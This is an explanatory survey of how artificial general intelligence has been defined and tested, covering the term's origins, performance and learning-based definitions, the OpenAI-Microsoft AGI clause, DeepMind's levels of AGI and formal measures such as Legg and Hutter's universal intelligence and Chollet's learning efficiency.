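# Definitions of artificial general intelligence and criticisms of component-based checklists

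## What does "artificial general intelligence" mean, and what is a definition of it for?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence whose abilities are general and not confined to a few tasks. People usually contrast it with narrow AI, such as a chess program that beats every human player but can do nothing else. The standard example of general intelligence is a human being, who can learn to cook, keep accounts and find the way home in a strange city. Researchers, companies and lawmakers agree on little more than this, and a single system can count as AGI under one definition and fall well short under another. The heads of two technology companies announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, but neither named a definition or a test, as the AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

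### Where the term comes from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), which warned that self-replicating factories and advanced AI could set off a new arms race. Gubrud used the term to name the kind of AI that would matter in such a race. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" he meant systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, that acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where the work would otherwise need a human mind. His examples included managing a mine and planning a battle. He added that such systems did not have to copy the brain or be conscious, so long as they could replace people in these tasks.

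This definition made sense for an analyst of arms races, because it identifies the point at which factories and armies can run without people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, quotes Gubrud's sentence without the words "industrial or military", which hides what he wanted the term for.

The term spread only after a second, independent coinage. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities "at the human level and beyond". He thought its provisional title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he asked friends for a better one. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Burnell and colleagues, Legg among them, date this to 2001, while Goertzel remembers "2002 or so". The editors had a reason to avoid the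 rival term "strong AI", because the philosopher John Searle had already used it for the claim that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. Goertzel did not love the new name either. He conceded that no real intelligence is totally general and that nobody has a clear idea of what "intelligence" means outside abstract mathematics.

Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), in *Artificial general intelligence*, presented the term as a name for a body of work that had lacked one. By the book's definition, which Burnell and colleagues quote, an AGI has "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", solves complex problems in a variety of contexts, and learns to solve problems that it did not know about when it was built. Unlike Gubrud's definition, this one leaves out human workers and includes learning and self-knowledge. The editors' opening chapter, Pennachin and Goertzel's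 *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, even mentions a program's own "thoughts, worries, feelings". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American, for *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024), that researchers adopted the term to return to the field's original goal after years of work on single tasks such as chess. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, thought the term was a pejorative aimed at everyone who did that narrower work.

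The meaning shifted again as companies adopted the term. *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (Science News, 2025) describes a narrowing from any task a person can do, including making coffee, to tasks a person can do at a computer, and then to most of the "economically valuable" ones. That sequence is a little too neat, because Legg and Goertzel popularised AGI as the ability to do the *cognitive* tasks that people typically do, with no robot body required, according to *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). But the shift towards economic value did happen, as in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

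Meanwhile, the level of ability expected of AGI rose. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, for *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence, a machine far beyond any human. Generality is separate from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but could attempt almost any question put in words. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) attribute the drift in meaning to self-interest, arguing that most definitions suit the economic arrangements of the people trying to build AGI.

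### Concepts, tests and mistakes

Much of the argument over AGI confuses a concept with the test for it. A driving test, for example, is a short trip on which an examiner judges whether someone is a competent driver, but competence is more than completing that trip. Operationalisation is the step from a concept to a procedure for deciding whether a given case falls under it, and it always involves choices. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, finds at least three choices in the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks": which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. Two researchers can therefore accept the phrase and still test for quite different things.

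A *necessary* condition is one that every case must meet. A competent driver must be able to see the road, though plenty of people with good eyesight cannot drive. A *sufficient* condition is enough by itself to establish that something is a case. Thirty years of driving a taxi without an accident would establish that someone is a competent driver, though most competent drivers have never driven a taxi. Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, holds that a definition should ideally give a condition that is both necessary and sufficient in all realistic situations.

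Passing a proposed test for AGI is rarely both necessary and sufficient for being one. In the Turing test, a program must pass for a human in typed conversation. Pennachin and Goertzel considered this sufficient but not necessary, since a machine without a body might be highly intelligent and still give itself away when asked what it is like to have the flu. Morris and colleagues argue that it is not sufficient, because language models already pass some versions and the test often reveals how easily people are fooled. They also discuss five tasks proposed by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, including understanding a novel and cooking in an arbitrary kitchen. They say that failing some of these may show that a system is not an AGI, but that it is unclear whether succeeding at all five would show that it is.

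Tests also give wrong results in individual cases. A learner who has memorised the examiner's route may pass a driving test without being able to drive anywhere else, which is a *false positive*. A good driver who panics beside an examiner and fails is a *false negative*. An AI system's high score may likewise reflect recall if the test questions were in its training data, so Burnell and colleagues want the questions kept private. False negatives occur in AI when something about the test set-up prevents a system from using an ability it has.

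### Models, agents and harnesses

A language model is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a huge set of adjustable numbers. Engineers train it to predict the next word in a passage of text. Doing this well requires grammar and considerable knowledge of the world. Developers then train the model further, for example to follow instructions and work through problems in steps. The numbers normally stay fixed once people start using the model, so it carries nothing over from one conversation to the next unless other software saves the material and adds it to the new conversation.

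An agent is a model set up to act. Software gives the model a goal, carries out the actions it proposes, such as running a program or opening a web page, returns the results, and repeats until the job is finished or abandoned. The harness is the software around the model that gives it instructions, tools and stored notes.

The harness can change a test result substantially. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI series of puzzle tests, ran OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, in which a system must explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without written instructions. The AGI Society reports that Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning from each request to the next. Whether someone calls the lower score a false negative or the higher one a false positive depends on whether they treat the preserved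 reasoning as part of the system under test or as outside help.

### Three families of definition

Most definitions of AGI belong to one of three families, which differ in what they count.

Performance definitions are based on what a system can do, usually in comparison with people, and not on how it does it. OpenAI's charter contains one. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, offers another, a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". Morris and colleagues turn the idea into a scale with two dimensions, how well a system performs and over how wide a range of tasks.

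Learning definitions of AGI are based on how well a system learns to do things it was not built for. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan defined AGI as AI that is not specialised for particular tasks but can learn as broad a range of them as a human can. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. Suppose two systems with the same prior knowledge play a new game equally well, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million. Under a performance definition they are equal, but under Chollet's the first is more intelligent. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects most definitions of AGI but grants that learning definitions have one advantage, a ready-made measure in the speed at which a system adapts to new tasks.

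Component definitions list parts or abilities and require all of them. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which it breaks down into ten abilities drawn from the psychology of human intelligence. Other definitions list internal mechanisms. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025), by Subasioglu and Subasioglu, requires six components, including the fusion of bodily senses and a set of built-in core directives that serve as basic drives.

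These types of definition overlap. Morris and colleagues, whose framework is about performance, include learning new skills among the tasks a general system must perform, and most ability lists rely on performance tests for each item. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) adds a category for definitions that trace general intelligence to a single unifying mechanism, and objects that the proposed mechanisms are often uncomputable or too abstract to refute. Some critics would drop the term "artificial general intelligence" altogether.

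Still, whether a system counts as AGI can depend on which family of definitions is used. Aguilera Briones tested the strong claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, applying several kinds of definition to evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held under a plain performance definition, but not under graded scales of capability, psychological ability lists or measures of learning efficiency. It could not be judged under the economic definition without evidence that the systems were replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did all the selecting and scoring alone, and the models have since changed, so the exercise is weak evidence about any particular system. It is better evidence that the definitions measure different things, because the facts about the systems were the same in every test.

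### What a definition is for

Wang distinguishes dictionary definitions, which describe how people already use a word, from working definitions, which propose a use for a particular purpose. He suggests that asking how well a working definition serves its purpose is more tractable than asking which definition of AGI is correct. Wang borrows four standards from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: a working definition should stay close to common usage, draw a sharp boundary, lead to fruitful research, and be simple. These standards conflict, since a simpler definition may be less fruitful, and Wang concludes that each researcher has to use judgement in weighting them. Much of that judgement depends on the definition's purpose, and the term "AGI" has at least four uses.

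One purpose of a definition is to settle forecasts. A forecast needs an event that people who disagree beforehand will all recognise afterwards, so a sharp boundary matters most. In expert surveys that Aguilera Briones cites, the dates for two milestones that could both be called AGI in conversation were 69 years apart. The median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047, while the full automation of labour did not reach even odds until 2116.

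A contract may also depend on the term, if one party's rights begin or end when the other builds AGI. Such a contract needs a threshold that an outsider can verify, and money is convenient because auditors can count it. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a test of this type for what he named "artificial capable intelligence", in which an AI is given $100,000 and has to make $1 million within several months. The result would be hard to dispute, but the test captures little of what general intelligence means. Morris and colleagues add that rewarding profit alone could encourage dangerous behaviour.

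Researchers, by contrast, need guidance on what to build. Subasioglu and Subasioglu complain that performance definitions offer none, and they have a point, since "outperform humans at most economically valuable work" doesn't help an engineer choose which mechanism to try next. A research definition can have unclear boundaries and allow for degrees, which would be unacceptable in a contract. Chollet's measure of learning efficiency has given researchers a target, but two companies in a dispute over rights would have to agree on the puzzles, the test harness and the allowance for prior knowledge before they could use it.

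Lawmakers mostly want a definition of AGI that gives them early warning. In January 2026, the Federation of American Scientists brought two members of the US Congress together with security experts to discuss how policymakers should understand advanced AI and which signs might precede more general and autonomous systems (*January 2026 AGI Global Risk*, 2026). A threshold of realised economic value is useful in a contract but gives poor warning, because the value appears only after companies deploy a system. Morris and colleagues observe that legal, ethical and social obstacles can keep a capable system from ever producing that value. If a law restricted deployment until AGI arrived, and recognised AGI by its earnings, the restriction could itself keep a system from reaching the threshold. For this sort of reason, Morris and colleagues define AGI by what a system could do, whether or not anyone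 has deployed it. Someone must then establish that potential in a laboratory, where both false positives and false negatives are likely. A regulator worried about catastrophe may accept some false positives in exchange for early notice, but a company that would lose contractual rights once AGI was recognised has a strong reason to reject them.

It also matters who writes the definition. Aguilera Briones argues that a criterion becomes suspect as a public standard, though not false, when its author profits from a particular verdict, much as a safety rule would be suspect if the regulated firm had drafted it. Wang told Scientific American that a regulation to fit all the definitions of AGI is "simply impossible". A statute that uses the term therefore has to adopt one definition, and that choice will determine which systems the law covers.

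## Is AGI the ability to do what people do?

Testing a machine against a performance definition requires deciding which people to compare it with, which tasks to compare them on, and whether its cost or need for supervision matters. The best-known proposals make these choices differently, and most leave several open.

### From conversation to employment

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the Turing test in 1950, under the name "imitation game", to replace the question whether machines can think. A judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine, and has to tell which is which. The result depends heavily on who the judge is and how long the conversation lasts. *What is AGI?*, an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes one attempt to set the terms, the $100,000 Loebner Prize. To win it, a program would have had to fool about half the judges during 30 minutes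 of free conversation, and to interpret pictures and sound as well. The game involves no physical work, and it penalises a machine for being better than people, since a program that instantly multiplied two ten-digit numbers would reveal that it was a machine.

Ben Goertzel and co-authors suggested the coffee test, which a robot passes if it can enter an average American house and work out how to make coffee, including finding the machine and understanding its buttons. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak had predicted in 2007 that nobody would ever build such a robot. The test requires physical skill and some independence, but only for one chore, and a company could build a robot that makes coffee in any kitchen and does nothing else. Goertzel's robot college student test would be harder to pass with a single-purpose machine, because the robot must enrol at a university, take classes as human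 students do and earn a degree. He did not specify the subject, though degrees in mathematics and nursing would require very different machines.

Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, preferred an employment test, in which AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. He later relaxed this, requiring only the potential to fully automate economically important jobs, partly because many present jobs will disappear. MIRI proposes making the test concrete with an agreed list of jobs and a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for an American lorry driver's licence. Someone would have to draw up the list, and the exams would not measure cost, so a machine could pass them all and still be too expensive to hire. MIRI also doubts that any single human could pass the exams for a long list of jobs. If so, Nilsson's "human-level" machine would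 have to match the whole workforce.

MIRI ranks these four tests by apparent difficulty, from conversation up to employment, but warns that experts have judged difficulty badly before. In 1958 Allen Newell and colleagues wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. Machines have since beaten the best players but could do little else. A researcher in the 1960s might have seen driverless cars as a sign of AGI, but Google's engineers got theirs to work partly by mapping almost every road in the country in advance. In both cases engineers found a way to do the task without general intelligence.

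### "Most economically valuable work"

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at most economically valuable work. This definition resembles Nilsson's test, but the charter includes no procedure for deciding when a system meets it.

The word "most" allows quite different thresholds. Suppose that 60 of every 100 workers in a country work in construction, cleaning or care, while the other 40 work at computers and earn two-thirds of all wages. A system that outperformed all the computer workers would outperform humans at most of the work by value but less than half of it by headcount. Marcus, in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, recalls, though he is not certain, that OpenAI once suggested 80%. The charter also doesn't specify whether "humans" means average workers or the best specialists, what the system may cost, or whether physical labour counts. Morris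 and colleagues infer from OpenAI's closure of its robotics division in 2021 that the company probably did not mean to include physical labour.

The charter also requires a high degree of autonomy, which is distinct from generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate several systems on both. They place AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, well below ChatGPT-3.5 in generality but above it in autonomy, because it plays whole games without supervision. Morris and colleagues also put autonomy on a separate scale, and point out that people may build an AGI and choose not to let it act alone. It is unclear whether such a system would satisfy the charter.

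Economic value is also an incomplete measure of intelligence. Morris and colleagues give artistic creativity and emotional intelligence as examples of abilities that may have no well-defined price, though they concede that the sales of a novel or the success of a chief executive can reflect these abilities indirectly.

Marcus's more basic objection is that companies could automate every job one at a time, each with its own specialised program. The result would transform the economy, and the charter's plural "systems" seems to allow it, yet none of the machines would be general. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) describes his earlier test, which avoided this problem by requiring a single system that could succeed at three or more of five tasks. But "single system" needs a definition too, because engineers could bundle the specialised programs behind one interface.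 MIRI calls such a bundle a "Kludge AI" and denies that it has general intelligence, on the grounds that it could not necessarily solve arbitrary new problems or apply what it learned in one field to another. That reason is sensible, but it concerns how the system would handle new work, which a list of existing jobs does not measure.

### A contract that depended on AGI

For several years a large amount of money depended on the meaning of AGI. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The programmer Simon Willison used the companies' own announcements to trace what followed. According to his *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have lapsed once OpenAI achieved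 AGI.

The charter's definition was too vague for that purpose. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Under a 2023 agreement that the companies had not published, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this threshold as an addition to a version of the charter's wording, so a system would have had to meet both conditions.

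Marcus, who took the definition to be about profit alone, replied that by this standard Apple's iPhone had achieved AGI long ago. The example shows that profit is not sufficient for general intelligence, since a narrow product can make large profits. If The Decoder's account is right, the iPhone would not qualify, because the definition also includes the charter's requirement that a system outperform people at most work. But in that case only the charter's requirement concerns generality, and the $100 billion threshold only delays when a system that already meets that requirement would count as AGI. The delay could have been long, as OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

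Profit is not a necessary condition either. Even a general system that is freely on sale might earn little if competitors offer equally good systems at cost. The reported wording requires only the *ability* to generate profits, but someone would then have to estimate what the system could earn, and the test would lose the main advantage of using money.

It also matters whose money is counted. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter that ended in September 2026, more than Microsoft made from its Xbox games business. Ten such quarters would add up to $100 billion, but this is revenue, not profit, and some of it is presumably what OpenAI pays for computing on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The figure is evidence of how much computing OpenAI buys and sells, but it is little evidence of how many kinds of task its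 models can do.

The companies then changed the agreement in stages. On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Fewer of the new terms depended on that decision. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI. OpenAI would still share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and until AGI, Azure would remain the only cloud service through which outside developers could access OpenAI's models. The announcement did not name the panel's members or state its criteria.

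On 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said jointly that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for recognising it had not changed. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement. Microsoft's licence would still run to 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison took the quoted phrase to mean that the AGI clause was dead, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported the same. Both companies had a strong incentive to find a workable test for AGI, but they replaced the test with fixed dates.

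### DeepMind's levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with a scale of performance levels. At each level, they separate narrow systems from general ones, which reach that level over a wide range of tasks. The examples below are theirs, from 2023.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing small online jobs through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
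| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a grammar checker | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

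From level 2 upwards, testers compare a system with adults who have the skill in question, so they would compare its written English only with that of people who are fluent and literate in English. To count as general at a given level, a system must reach that level's threshold on most cognitive tasks, and it may do better on some. Morris and colleagues judged that the best language models of September 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple programming, but only Emerging at most other tasks. They consider "Competent AGI" the best match for many earlier definitions of AGI, and place the definition in OpenAI's charter higher, at level 4.

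One principle Morris and colleagues propose is to judge a system by its capabilities, not by the processes that produce them, so an AGI does not need to be conscious or understand things as a human does. They note that transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, succeed without learning as humans do, which suggests that a brain-like process is not necessary. The principle is also practical, because researchers can score a task but have no agreed method for detecting consciousness. Morris and colleagues allow that measures of process may become usable if researchers get better at reading the internal workings of neural networks.

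The framework is not yet a test, because Morris and colleagues deliberately left the list of tasks open. They also didn't specify what share of the tasks a system must pass. They expect it to be very high but below 100%, since people are generally intelligent and still fail at some things. It is also unsettled whether the humans in the comparison may use AI tools. They would prefer to compare a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety aids. They want testers to keep adding new tasks. In 2026, another DeepMind team, Burnell and colleagues, proposed a set of cognitive abilities to measure.

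The choice of tasks could even change a human's level. If the list consisted of everyday activities such as following a conversation or planning a trip, a typical adult would be near the 50th percentile and count as Competent. If it consisted of translation, radiology and contract law, the same adult would be unskilled at nearly everything and count as Emerging at best. A percentile is therefore hard to interpret without a fixed list of tasks.

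Kasirzadeh and Gabriel raise a different problem. Generality, they argue, comes in degrees, and anyone forecasting a system's impact needs to know how general it is. The DeepMind table has six rows for performance but only two columns for breadth, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose six levels of generality:

- no ability in any domain
- mastery of one task
- mastery of a family of related tasks, such as board games
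- success across several domains that call on different cognitive abilities
- success across most human cognitive domains
- the full range of human cognitive tasks

They put AlphaGo at the second of these levels and ChatGPT-3.5 at the fourth. This is a fair criticism of the table, but less so of the underlying definition, because a "range of tasks" can be wider or narrower. The finer scale also requires someone to decide how many domains there are before saying that a system has mastered most of them, so a system's level could change if law and medicine counted as one domain instead of two.

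### Ten tasks and a pass mark of eight

Marcus has gone further than most critics in naming specific tasks. He and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet at 10:1 odds on what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. According to the AGI Society, they specified that success at eight of ten tasks would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Marcus cited the ten tasks again in September 2026, when Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived.

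Three of the tasks involve understanding a new film, a new novel and a new video game. Two involve writing short biographies and legal briefs without inventing facts. Two are technical tasks: writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code and translating mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. The last three are to write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, and make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Unlike Marcus's earlier list of five, which included cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, this one has no physical task.

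Almost no human would pass. Three of the ten tasks call for prize-winning work, so anyone who completes eight must succeed at one or more of those three. Someone who managed only one of them, such as a Nobel-level discovery, would also have to complete all seven less demanding tasks, including the legal briefs and the bug-free code. Readers of the post in which Marcus and Brundage announced the bet noticed the problem at once. One estimated that the tasks would require an AI to be better than 99.99999% of people, which would leave about 800 people who could do as well, and even that seems too many for eight tasks out of ten.

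The list still has some use. A machine that did eight of these things would have a strong claim to generality, so passing may be close to sufficient for general intelligence. But nearly all people would fail, so passing cannot be necessary unless nearly all people lack general intelligence. A machine that fails might still be as general as any person.

The list is also vague in places. One reader pointed out that the bet did not specify whether an AI has to succeed repeatedly, or whether one legal brief without invented cases would be enough. Another objected that 10,000 lines of code could be an operating system kernel or something much simpler, and that some programming languages express far more logic per line than others. A third thought that a specialised system such as AlphaFold might make the scientific discovery, which would be impressive but not evidence of generality unless the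 same system could do the other tasks. The judges have broad discretion to settle such cases, so the verdict would depend partly on their opinion of what the tasks were meant to show.

MIRI has a possible defence of tests that no individual could pass. It suggests that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all of the vocational exams in Nilsson's test if they had a lifetime to train for each one. An AGI would supposedly train itself much faster. This is a plausible account of what makes people general even though each can do only a few jobs well, but it relies on what people could learn to do, which a test of present performance does not measure.

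## Is AGI the ability to learn what one was not built for?

Learning-based definitions of AGI are mainly about what a system could learn to do, and give much less weight to the skills it already has. The main versions differ in how they measure learning, and in whether they take into account what the system knew at the start or the resources it uses.

### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter wanted a measure that would work for any machine, whatever its body or senses. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected informal definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their framework an agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds with observations and rewards. The rewards show the agent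 how well it is doing, much as treats do for a dog in training. They then expressed the definition as an equation:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- μ is a single environment.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer can simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment, from 0 to 1.
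- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each additional bit.

The weights are necessary because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally in a finite total. Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter wanted an agent to do better on average if it prefers the simpler pattern.

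The measure strongly favours breadth. Legg and Hutter compared the chess computer Deep Blue with a basic program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards and usually repeats the best one. The basic program scores higher because it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment, while Deep Blue can only play chess. The equation gives a score but no threshold, so it does not determine when a machine becomes an AGI. A human's score would be an obvious threshold, but nobody knows what it is. Legg and Hutter wondered whether people, whose brains are specialised for human senses, would do much better than some learning algorithms.

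*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for how those environments are weighted. This matters because a different principle would give different weights, which can change which of two agents ranks higher.

### The choice of reference machine

Even someone who accepts Occam's razor has to decide what counts as simple. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, and Legg and Hutter measure it on a *reference machine*, an idealised computer that in effect fixes the language. Suppose the only environments are a coin game and a maze. In one language the coin game takes 2 bits to describe and the maze takes 5, so their weights are 2^(−2) = 0.25 and 2^(−5) = 0.03125. In another language the lengths are swapped, and so are the weights.

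| | Reward in coin game | Reward in maze | Score with coin game 2 bits, maze 5 bits | Score with coin game 5 bits, maze 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.228 | 0.053 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.156 | 0.266 |

Agent A's score in the first language is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.03125 × 0.1, or about 0.228, which puts it ahead of B. B leads by a wide margin in the other language, although neither agent's behavior changes.

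Legg and Hutter knew about this problem. They replied that a program for one machine will also run on another if it comes with a translation program, so changing machines can lengthen a description by at most the length of the translator. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, provided that the reference machines are simple. But even a 20-bit translator could change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million, and Legg and Hutter conceded that nobody had found an elegant solution.

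Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how serious the problem is in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and always picks the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run AIXI, but it has the highest possible universal intelligence if the measure uses the same reference machine as the agent. Leike and Hutter imagined an environment in which AIXI's usual first action brings no reward ever again, while any other first action brings the maximum reward forever. If the measure uses a reference machine that gives this environment almost all the weight, AIXI scores close to zero. They also showed that, with a similar choice of reference machine, any computable way of behaving, including doing nothing, can score close to the maximum.

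A defender can object that such machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that they should count as unnatural, but a natural machine is hard to define. Markus Müller had earlier tried to derive one from how easily machines simulate each other, but the calculation had no stable solution. Requiring a short translator to and from some standard machine would still leave someone to choose the standard. These results concern the worst case and do not show that switching between two ordinary programming languages would reorder real AI systems, but they do show that the score depends on human choices.

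There is also no computer program that can calculate K in general. To be sure that a program is the shortest description of an environment, one would have to rule out every shorter program, and some of those may run forever without anyone being able to prove it. Legg and Hutter answer that they proposed a definition, not a test. They compare it with the mathematical definition of a random sequence as one without any regularity. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, but statisticians can check for many, and it would be a mistake to redefine randomness as passing their checks.

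Researchers have also looked for approximations. Legg and Hutter suggested generating environments at random, or replacing K with a measure that is computable because it also counts a program's running time. José Hernández-Orallo had already used such a measure in his C-Test, which asks people or machines to continue sequences such as a, d, g, j. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to turn the equation into a practical test. The AGI Society also mentions an approach by Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, which uses automatically generated interactive environments and allows for agents that work at different speeds. Approximation is a good answer to the complaint about computability, but every practical version still has to use a particular reference machine.

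### Wang, Chollet and Bennett

Pei Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment "with insufficient knowledge and resources". Such a system has limited memory and time, and must act before it knows everything relevant. Wang's reasoning program, NARS, revises its conclusions as new and uncertain evidence comes in. A calculator, by contrast, applies a complete procedure and never needs to adapt.

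Legg and Hutter thought the resource limits were either unnecessary, because every real system has them, or wrong. They argued that if someone invented a vastly more powerful type of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also argued that people would not call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

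The disagreement is clearest for a gigantic table that lists the right action for every possible history. Leike and Hutter note that a program could get a high universal intelligence score by memorising what AIXI would do for enough steps, if later rewards counted for little. From outside, such a table would seem to learn, because its actions would depend on what had happened so far. Legg and Hutter would call it intelligent if it worked. Wang's definition would not, because all the adapting happened before the table started running. Which verdict is better depends on the purpose. A user may care only about the table's answers, but a researcher who wants to know how a system could cope without such a table learns little from it.

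François Chollet's measure of learning efficiency puts more emphasis on what happened beforehand. In 2019 he expressed it as a formula based on program length. Leaving out several weights, the contribution of a single task is:

generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

*Priors* are the share of the solution that the system has before training. *Experience* is the relevant information it gains in training, measured on the same scale. *Generalisation difficulty* is the share of the solution that the training examples don't reveal. Dividing by priors and experience prevents developers from raising a system's score just by building in the answer or supplying endless practice.

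Suppose that two systems end up playing a game equally well, and that 60% of the solution goes beyond the practice rounds. The novice system starts with 20% of the solution and gains 20% from practice, so its score is 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 0.2) = 1.5. The veteran system starts with 50% and gains 30%, so its score is 0.6 ÷ (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.75. By Chollet's measure, the novice is twice as intelligent on this task.

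Nobody can calculate these shares exactly, for the same reason that nobody can calculate K. They also may not capture everything people mean by intelligence. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but questions whether the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. A chess grandmaster who learned slowly may still strike people as intelligent.

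Bennett (2025), in *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, objects more broadly that Chollet's measure and Legg and Hutter's are both subjective because they assign intelligence to software alone. He argues that software affects the world only through the hardware that runs it, and that the environment determines whether it succeeds. The same chess program might win a timed game on a fast computer and lose on a slow one. Bennett would therefore assess software, body and environment together. He counts one system as more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, and some more.

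Bennett defines an AGI as an "artificial scientist", a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. It must be able to plan useful experiments, learn about cause and effect, and balance gaining knowledge against using it, which requires autonomy and motives as well as learning. This is a helpful description of open-ended learning, but Bennett's comparison does not rank two systems when each can do something the other cannot. This may be true of a biologist and a physicist, so to apply the standard "at least as generally as a human scientist", someone must still decide which abilities to compare.

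### ARC-AGI-3

Chollet's ideas have led to a series of practical tests. He co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, whose standard for AGI is a system that can learn every skill people can, just as efficiently. The foundation's latest test consists of small video games without instructions. As *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes them, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, can press a few keys or select a cell, and must work out both the controls and the goal. The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes do not help.

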